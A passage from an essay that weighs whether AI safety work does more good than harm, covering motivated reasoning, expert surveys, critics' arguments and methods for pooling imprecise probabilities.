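This bias can be expensive. In a related experiment from *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had pairs bargain under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. Strikes lasted longer when the pairs' judgements of a fair outcome were more biased.

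A supporter of safety work who reads a list of stories about how such work could backfire is like a participant who already knows their role. They will probably notice flaws sooner in a story that would block their own project than in one that would block somebody else's.

In a 2016 essay, Gregory Lewis described a warning sign called "suspicious convergence". Lewis imagines someone who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When a friend mentions caring more about human welfare, the person replies that giving to the opera is best for that too. The same act would rarely be best for two such different aims, so the person probably chose the opera first and found the arguments later.

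Similar suspicion is appropriate when someone asks which probability functions are reasonable and ends up with exactly the set that permits what they already wanted to do. Suppose an impartial inquiry would produce a set favourable to safety work 30% of the time, and a motivated one would always do so. If the two were equally likely to begin with, a favourable result raises the chance that the inquiry was motivated from 50% to about 77%. An onlooker should therefore give less weight to that person's judgement that the excluded functions are unreasonable, though the result is no evidence that safety work is harmful.

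### A parity test

A supporter of exclusion could guard against this bias by copying the lawsuit experiment and choosing a rule before knowing which side it favours. The rule might exclude every probability function that conflicts with a claim accepted by at least two-thirds of the people who know a technology best, without mentioning AI safety. The supporter would then have to apply the rule to AI developers' belief that their own work is beneficial.

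The table compares the majority on safety research with four more optimistic opinions about AI. The 87% figure comes from O'Donovan and colleagues, and the rest come from Grace and colleagues.

| Opinion | Who answered | Share who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Society should prioritize safety research more | 1,329 AI researchers, 2023 | 70% |
| Human-level AI is more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones | about 2,700 AI researchers, 2023 | 68% |
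| Optimism about where "we will land with AI in the end" | 216 computer science professors, 2023 | 72% |
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 4,260 AI researchers, 2024 | 87% |
| It is not plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 327 computational linguistics researchers, 2022 | 64% |

Any threshold that lets the rule protect the majority opinion on safety research also protects optimism about AI. With a threshold of two-thirds, the rule would exclude probability functions under which AI is more likely to turn out badly than well. Lowering the threshold to 60% would also exclude functions under which an AI catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war is plausible. Raising it above 70% would disqualify the majority on safety research, but two of the optimistic majorities would still qualify.

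The last row is also closer than the first to the kind of agreement the consensus argument requires. Its respondents denied that a catastrophe was even plausible, whereas the people who wanted more safety research did not say that anyone who disagreed was unreasonable. Opinions have probably changed since the 2022 survey, but a supporter of the argument who dismisses that survey as too old should also hesitate over the safety figure from 2023.

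Most supporters of safety work would, with good reason, refuse to exclude the pessimistic probability functions about AI. AI developers profit from their technology, and people who expected it to end in disaster may never have joined the field. But similar objections apply to safety specialists' opinion of safety work. The same problem arose with a larger majority at OpenAI in November 2023, when 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Sam Altman as chief executive, according to Transformer. Their agreement did not make it unreasonable to doubt Altman's leadership.

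The test shows that a rule based on majorities alone excludes pessimism that the rule's own supporters consider reasonable. It does not show that optimism about AI would make safety work pointless. Of the AI researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and safety work could be very valuable given probabilities like theirs.

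### Replies to the test

A motive does not make a belief false. A surgeon who earns money from an operation can be right that the patient needs it, and a safety researcher can be right about safety work, so nobody can refute the researcher's arguments by pointing to their salary. But the consensus argument requires outsiders to rely on the researcher's agreement without judging those arguments. The salary is then relevant, because the value of that agreement depends on whether the researcher would have agreed anyway.

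Another reply is that the two groups' motives differ. Capabilities researchers, who make AI systems more powerful, have financial reasons to dismiss the risks, and some safety researchers have given up money or lost their jobs after raising them. A supporter could therefore count only opinions that go against the speaker's interests. This rule is fair to both sides, and it helps the claim that AI is dangerous, since many people who make that claim build AI for a living. Critics would reply that alarming predictions can also serve AI builders' interests by making their products sound impressive. Van Erven worries that talk of extinction draws attention away from more urgent problems.

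The rule gives much less support to the claim that safety work is better than inaction, because safety specialists have an interest in endorsing safety work. The opinions of the wider group of AI researchers are more useful evidence, since some of those who want society to prioritize safety research might lose funding to it. But their opinions don't settle whether the work does more good than harm.

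### Convenient ranges on the other side

People who think nobody can tell whether safety work does good can also choose their probability functions conveniently. In an online discussion in 2019, MacAskill gave the example of someone deciding whether to join the safety team at DeepMind. She is confident that faster AI development would be bad, but does not know whether taking the job would speed it up or slow it down. Her credence ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, so neither choice is better. A critic replied that this range was remarkably convenient because it is centred on exactly 0.5, where the considerations balance. If it ran from 0.51 to 0.71, the same choice would be better under every function.

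The objection is powerful against narrow ranges. If gains and losses are equal, and a range of width 0.2 is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, it has only a 25% chance of including 0.5. But any range at least 0.5 wide must include 0.5. Someone who thinks the evidence supports only a very wide range, such as 0.2 to 0.9, therefore does not need to choose its centre carefully, though critics will ask how they chose the width.

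The critic also argued that vague credences lead to worse predictions. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, cites evidence that rounding forecasts into seven bins significantly reduces the accuracy of even mediocre forecasters. Each bin is about 0.14 wide, narrower than the range in MacAskill's example. However, rounding can only remove information that a forecast contains, and the dispute is partly about whether opinions about the far future contain any.

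Rejecting sets of probabilities altogether would be drastic. Clifton observes in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* that anyone who would refuse to put the chance of rain at 0.50496847 already accepts some imprecision, so the argument is about how much. But Carr (2019) argues in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* that sets face the same charge of arbitrariness that led people to prefer them to single probabilities. If no reason supports a credence of exactly 0.6, it is hard to see what would support a range that ends at exactly 0.6.

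Pessimists can also have personal reasons to keep their opinions. The forum user Violet Hour notes that people who predict disaster often say they would love to be wrong. They would probably be glad if the disaster didn't happen, but they may be much less happy to learn that their reasoning was bad. A philosopher known for arguing that nobody can tell whether safety work helps could be in the same position.

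DiGiovanni proposes setting credences by principles that don't depend on what one wants to do, such as fit with the evidence, a preference for simpler hypotheses, and deference. A choice is arbitrary if it adds something beyond these principles. This is a reasonable standard for both sides, though the principles are vague enough to leave room for bias. Because deference is one of them, a sceptic about safety work also has to decide how much weight to give expert opinion, and should do so before learning what the experts think.

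## What disagreement among informed people does to the set

Anyone who gives weight to expert opinion has to count the dissenters as well as the majority. In 2026 several well-informed people publicly criticised AI safety work or the places where people do it. Most of their claims are narrower than they appear, and they bear on the credal set in different ways.

### Criticism of where people do safety work

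Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible. In October 2026, he appealed to AI company staff in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argues that the companies' safety efforts do not slow a dangerous race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He grants that staff have real reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He invites those who leave to do safety work elsewhere, for example at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025.

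Bengio could be right that safety researchers would do more good at a nonprofit even if their work at a company is much better than nothing. His appeal is therefore evidence about where to do safety work, not whether to do it. He also has an interest here, since LawZero wants to hire these people.

A month earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and accused both of acting irresponsibly. He did not work on safety. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it is under but did not call it fake. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill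 us all'* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors but thought the race would push companies to cut corners.

Coxon's resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish translation, comes closest to criticising safety work where it discusses attempts to rush alignment. He thinks such attempts should require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. He would prefer coordination between companies and perhaps a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities, which many people would also count as safety work.

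Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him about the danger but drew other conclusions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes moving to METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems from outside. Benton complains that competition makes companies invest too little in safety, which doesn't imply that they should invest nothing. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explains the opposite move, from a foundation to a company.

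### Safety research that speeds up AI

In the 2026 essay *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes the more serious charge that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI capabilities over the past decade. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Alignment researchers developed it partly as a step towards supervising very capable systems, but it also made chatbots much more useful. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times its size trained without it. OpenAI then used RLHF in ChatGPT, which drew many billions of dollars into AI.

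Andrew Critch generalises the point in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*. He claims that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer, because whenever someone finds a new way to make AI do what people want, companies immediately use it to ship products faster.

Research can do harm in this way even if it helps safety more than it helps capabilities. Suppose that making advanced AI safe requires 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can divide up 900 person-years of that work, but the other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, however many people join. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Now suppose a discovery completes all 900 person-years of divisible work at once but brings dangerous AI forward by two years. That leaves 24 years, so the four slow projects will not be finished in time.

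People who do such research have replies. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good dialogue. He also argues that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making later progress faster and more abrupt. Ngo answers that safety researchers have used this kind of argument to defend speeding up almost every ingredient of AI progress, which leaves little to slow it down later. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on language models at OpenAI and DeepMind before moving to a government institute, accepts that safety work inside companies speeds up AI. He believes the benefits outweigh this in many cases, but says he found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day". *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, which discusses deliberately speeding up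 the AI abilities most useful for alignment, also concedes that some general speed-up is to be expected.

Ngo doubts that he can reason reliably about consequences on a global scale, so he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He is confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power, and he refuses to defer to the field's consensus about which research will help. In a credal set, his position seems closer to a range of probabilities that alignment research helps, from below one half to above it, than to a single low probability.

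Two papers raise the other worry from earlier, that obedient AI may obey the wrong people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats this as an empirical question whose answer depends on the technique. It recommends looking for methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over the AI's behaviour. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that governments and companies could use alignment methods for censorship. But it opposes stopping alignment research, citing reports of faulty chatbots driving people to suicide and the greater danger from systems that act with little human oversight.

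### Whether anyone rejects all safety work

None of these critics claims that safety work as a whole is worse than inaction, and it is hard to find a named expert who does. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues only that technical research raises the risk unless people also do far more advocacy for safer AI, and that advocacy is safety work too.

Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, mentions that some people think the field has done net harm so far. Schmied disagrees, but puts the chance that it has done net good at about 60% and is very unsure of that figure. Schmied also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who has spent years funding and working on AI safety. Karnofsky calls it a great cause, but suspects that the odds of doing good rather than harm are worse than 51 to 49.

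Supporters with opinions like these may be enough to block a preference for safety work. If the work has a 51% chance of helping, its expected value is negative if the possible harm is 5% larger than the possible gain (0.51 − 0.49 × 1.05 = −0.0045). At 60%, the harm has to be more than 1.5 times the gain for the expected value to be negative. But someone who holds the 60% figure loosely presumably finds some figures below 50% reasonable too.

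The narrower criticisms matter most to someone choosing a particular project. A donor considering a grant for RLHF research at a leading AI company should take Ngo's and Critch's arguments into account, but these arguments hardly affect a grant for advocacy. The criticisms matter less to someone judging the whole field, because experts can disagree about every project and still agree about the total. In the table, three experts estimate the value of three projects compared with inaction, and each expert's total is the sum of their three estimates.

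| | Project A | Project B | Project C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | −2 | +3 | +3 | +4 |
| Second expert | +3 | −2 | +3 | +4 |
| Third expert | +3 | +3 | −2 | +4 |

If the credal set contains all three experts' functions, maximality does not favour any single project over inaction, because each project has one opponent, but it does favour funding all three together. A funder could therefore act despite some disagreement by spreading money across projects with different critics. This fails if the experts expect more harm from the projects they oppose, since changing each −2 to −7 makes every expert's total −1. It also fails if one objection applies to all the projects, as the worry about speeding up AI does to much technical research.

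### Combining experts without choosing between them

The philosopher Isaac Levi, in *Consensus as Shared Agreement and Outcome of Inquiry* (1985), distinguished the consensus people start an investigation with from the consensus they may later reach based on what they find. He argued that people who disagree and want to investigate together should begin from what they share and suspend judgement on the rest, so that they don't settle the dispute in anyone's favour before they investigate. For Levi, suspending judgement between two probability functions means treating both as permissible, along with every weighted average of them.

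Suppose three experts put the chance that a safety project helps at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. Levi starts with the whole range from 0.3 to 0.8. The table compares this with some other ways of combining the experts' estimates. It gives the project's expected value if the possible gain is 1 and the possible loss is 1 or 3.

| Method | Chance that the project helps | Expected value, if the loss is 1 | Expected value, if the loss is 3 |
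|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole range | 0.3 to 0.8 | −0.4 to +0.6 | −1.8 to +0.2 |
| Take the average | 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Take the median | 0.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Drop the dissenter | 0.7 to 0.8 | +0.4 to +0.6 | −0.2 to +0.2 |

If gain and loss are equal, every method except keeping the whole range favours the project. Adding ninety-seven more experts at 0.8 would raise the average to about 0.79 but not change the range, so the lone dissenter would still prevent a preference for the project. If the loss is three times the gain, dropping the dissenter no longer produces that preference, because the expert at 0.7, who thinks the project will probably work, still assigns it a negative expected value.

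There are technical reasons to keep the range. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, Rush Stewart and Ignacio Ojea Quintana (2018) consider the requirement that combining opinions and updating them on evidence should give the same result in either order. Averaging fails this requirement. Suppose all three experts learn of evidence that is four times as likely if the project helps as if it backfires. Updating first and then averaging gives 0.83, while averaging first and then updating gives 0.86. Some other methods that produce a single probability pass this test but fail others. Keeping the whole range gives 0.63 to 0.94 in either order.

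In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Lee Elkin and Gregory Wheeler (2018) object that averaging can destroy agreement. Suppose one expert gives a probability of 0.8 to a safety technique working and 0.8 to governments regulating AI well, while another gives 0.3 to each. Both experts consider the two claims independent. Averaging their probability functions gives 0.55 to each claim but 0.365 to both being true, whereas independence would require 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. On the averaged function, learning that the technique works raises the probability of good regulation from 0.55 to 0.66, although both experts consider it irrelevant. Keeping the two functions separate avoids this problem, but adding any mixture of them brings it back, so someone who wants to preserve this kind of agreement has a reason to give up convexity.

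Neither argument helps decide whose opinions to include. If one credible dissenter is enough to keep a probability function that gives backfire a lot of weight in the set, people will argue about who is credible instead of which functions are reasonable. Levi's proposal is also only a starting point for inquiry. People who begin with a range from 0.3 to 0.8 can still rule out its lower end if they find good evidence against it.

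Keeping the range can also discard evidence. Three experts who each put the chance at 0.7 for different reasons may together justify a figure well above 0.7, but the pooled range contains only 0.7. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Kenny Easwaran and colleagues, 2016) proposes a rule that multiplies the experts' odds. If the person starts undecided and the experts have independent evidence, three opinions of 0.7 justify a credence of about 0.93. For experts at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the rule gives 0.8, because the last two cancel out. The rule treats agreement as additional evidence, but AI safety specialists share too many sources for anyone to assume that their evidence is independent.

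### Weighting and trimming

Giving the dissenter less weight is a compromise between keeping and dropping them. In the example with equal gain and loss, if the two supporters share the remaining weight equally, inaction is better only if the dissenter gets more than about 56% of the weight. Few people would give one of three experts that much, so a weighted average would usually favour the project.

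The weights need a justification, though. The statistician Roger Cooke developed a method that asks experts test questions whose answers the analyst knows. Experts who do well get more weight, and those who score below a cut-off get none. The method can therefore exclude people with popular opinions if they score poorly, and keep a lone dissenter who scores well. Nobody knows the answers to any test questions that would be suitable for judgements about the long-run value of safety work.

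Trimming drops the most extreme opinions without testing anyone. It helps when extreme answers tend to be mistakes, such as a survey respondent typing 3% instead of 30% or misreading the question. But someone like Critch, who has published a detailed argument, has not misread the question. Dropping an opinion because it is far from the others also assumes the others are near the truth, which is in dispute.

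Any particular amount of trimming is also hard to defend. Suppose eight experts put the chance that a project helps at 0.8 and two put it at 0.3. Dropping the highest and lowest answers leaves one dissenter, so there is still no preference for the project. Dropping two answers from each end leaves only answers of 0.8, which favour the project. Whoever chooses the cut-off knows which result it will produce. Discarding functions that predicted evidence badly also requires a cut-off, but at least it excludes them for their poor predictions rather than for being unpopular. Some doubters keep quiet, so the number of public dissenters is a poor guide to how much of the field's opinion a cut-off would discard.

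### Wider sets for higher stakes

Agreement can be useful without excluding anything. In *Confidence and Decision*, Brian Hill (2013) represents a person's beliefs with several nested credal sets. The narrowest contains the probability functions the person finds most plausible, and each wider set adds less plausible ones. A person is very confident of a claim if it is true under every function in a wide set, and less confident if it is true only throughout a narrow one.

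The person then chooses a set to suit the stakes. A narrow set is enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella, but deciding whether to build a nuclear power station requires a wider one. How quickly the set should widen as the stakes rise depends on how cautious the person is, so two people with the same beliefs may use different sets for the same decision.

Hill's approach works with several decision rules. The table applies maximality to three sets, again with equal gain and loss.

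| Stakes | Chance that safety work helps | Expected value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.55 to 0.7 | +0.1 to +0.4 | Safety work is better |
| Medium | 0.4 to 0.8 | −0.2 to +0.6 | No preference |
| High | 0.2 to 0.9 | −0.6 to +0.8 | No preference |

Expert agreement could affect which set a probability function belongs to. If a function gives heavy weight to backfire and nearly all experts consider it far-fetched, a person might leave it out of the narrow set but keep it in the wide one. They could then rely on the majority for small decisions without calling the minority unreasonable.

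This is a problem for the usual case for safety work, which is that the whole future may depend on it. On Hill's approach, stakes that high call for the widest set, and a preference for safety work is hardest to justify with that set. A supporter could reply that a single donation of $100 is low-stakes because it will almost certainly change nothing. But Greaves and MacAskill's argument depends on multiplying a tiny change in probability by an enormous future. It would be odd to count the size of the future when calculating the benefit and ignore it when choosing the set.

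*Climate Change Assessments* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2017) applies the approach to reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which often give both a probability and a level of confidence. In 2013 the panel judged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere was likely to warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, with high confidence. It judged warming of more than 6 degrees very unlikely (a probability of at most 10%), but with only medium confidence.

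A probability function that gives a 15% chance to warming above 6 degrees conflicts with the medium-confidence finding, so it lies outside the narrower set. It can be consistent with the high-confidence finding, so it may belong to the wider set. A council choosing a road surface could ignore it, but engineers designing flood defences for a large city might have to take it into account.

The IPCC bases its confidence ratings on both the evidence and how much experts agree, so it does not give its highest rating to a finding with strong agreement but limited evidence. By that standard, even unanimous support among AI safety specialists would not justify high confidence that safety work improves the far future, because nobody has observed its effects there.

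### Degrees of justification

Vinding's degrees of betterness require only one credal set. If gain and loss are equal, the experts' probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 give expected values from −0.4 to +0.6. Vinding's simple formula then gives 0.2, a slight lean towards the project. Vinding would bet in proportion to that lean instead of treating the comparison as entirely undecided.

The formula reduces a dissenter's influence, but it doesn't give an opinion more weight when more experts share it. Adding ninety-seven experts at 0.8 leaves the result at 0.2, because only the highest and lowest opinions count. If the dissenter moves from 0.3 to 0.1, the result falls to about −0.14 and favours inaction, even if ninety-nine experts still support the project. For degrees of justification to let the majority prevail, the formula would also have to depend on how many experts hold each opinion, without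 counting people who merely repeat each other.

When neither of two acts is better under every function, Vinding suggests comparing the midpoints of their ranges. Clifton objected that something unrelated to the choice can then reverse the result. Vinding gives an example with four functions and a background event that will happen whichever act the person chooses.

| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Midpoint |
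|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Act B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Background event | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Act A and the event | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Act B and the event | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Act A has the higher midpoint on its own, but act B does once the event is included. Vinding considers maximality's implications worse and thinks this reversal may be acceptable, because the comparison is about total outcomes. Someone comparing safety work only with inaction can avoid the problem by applying the formula to the difference between the two under each function. But with three or more acts, comparing differences can produce a cycle, in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

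A commenter on Vinding's essay doubted that the size of the range means anything. The commenter argued that a set contains several probability functions only because the person lacks sufficient reason to choose between them, and so has no basis for calling one an outlier or counting how many favour an act. Vinding replied that people who can tell plausible functions from implausible ones can probably also tell that some are more plausible than others. Hill's nested sets also depend on people having this ability.

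Critics could also object that both proposals bring back the precision that credal sets were meant to avoid. Under Hill's proposal, a person who could not say whether the chance was 0.60 or 0.61 has to set the boundaries of several sets and decide how high the stakes must be for each. Under Vinding's, the same person has to give exact endpoints for a range. If Hill's narrowest set began at 0.49 instead of 0.55, the person would not prefer safety work even at the lowest stakes. On Vinding's formula, a range that ends at 0.8 favours the project only if it begins above 0.2.

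As Vinding points out, maximality also depends on where a set ends, and moving a boundary slightly changes a graded result only slightly. This is a good reply when the ends are roughly known. But DiGiovanni sees no reason to think an act's best case is larger or smaller than its worst case once one allows for consequences nobody has thought of. If that is right, even the sign of the result is unknown. Vinding answers that the evidence favours some strategies more strongly than others, and would wager first on research that improves these estimates and on building up money and people for later. Vinding suggests work on making AI systems cooperative only tentatively, as a candidate for after that.
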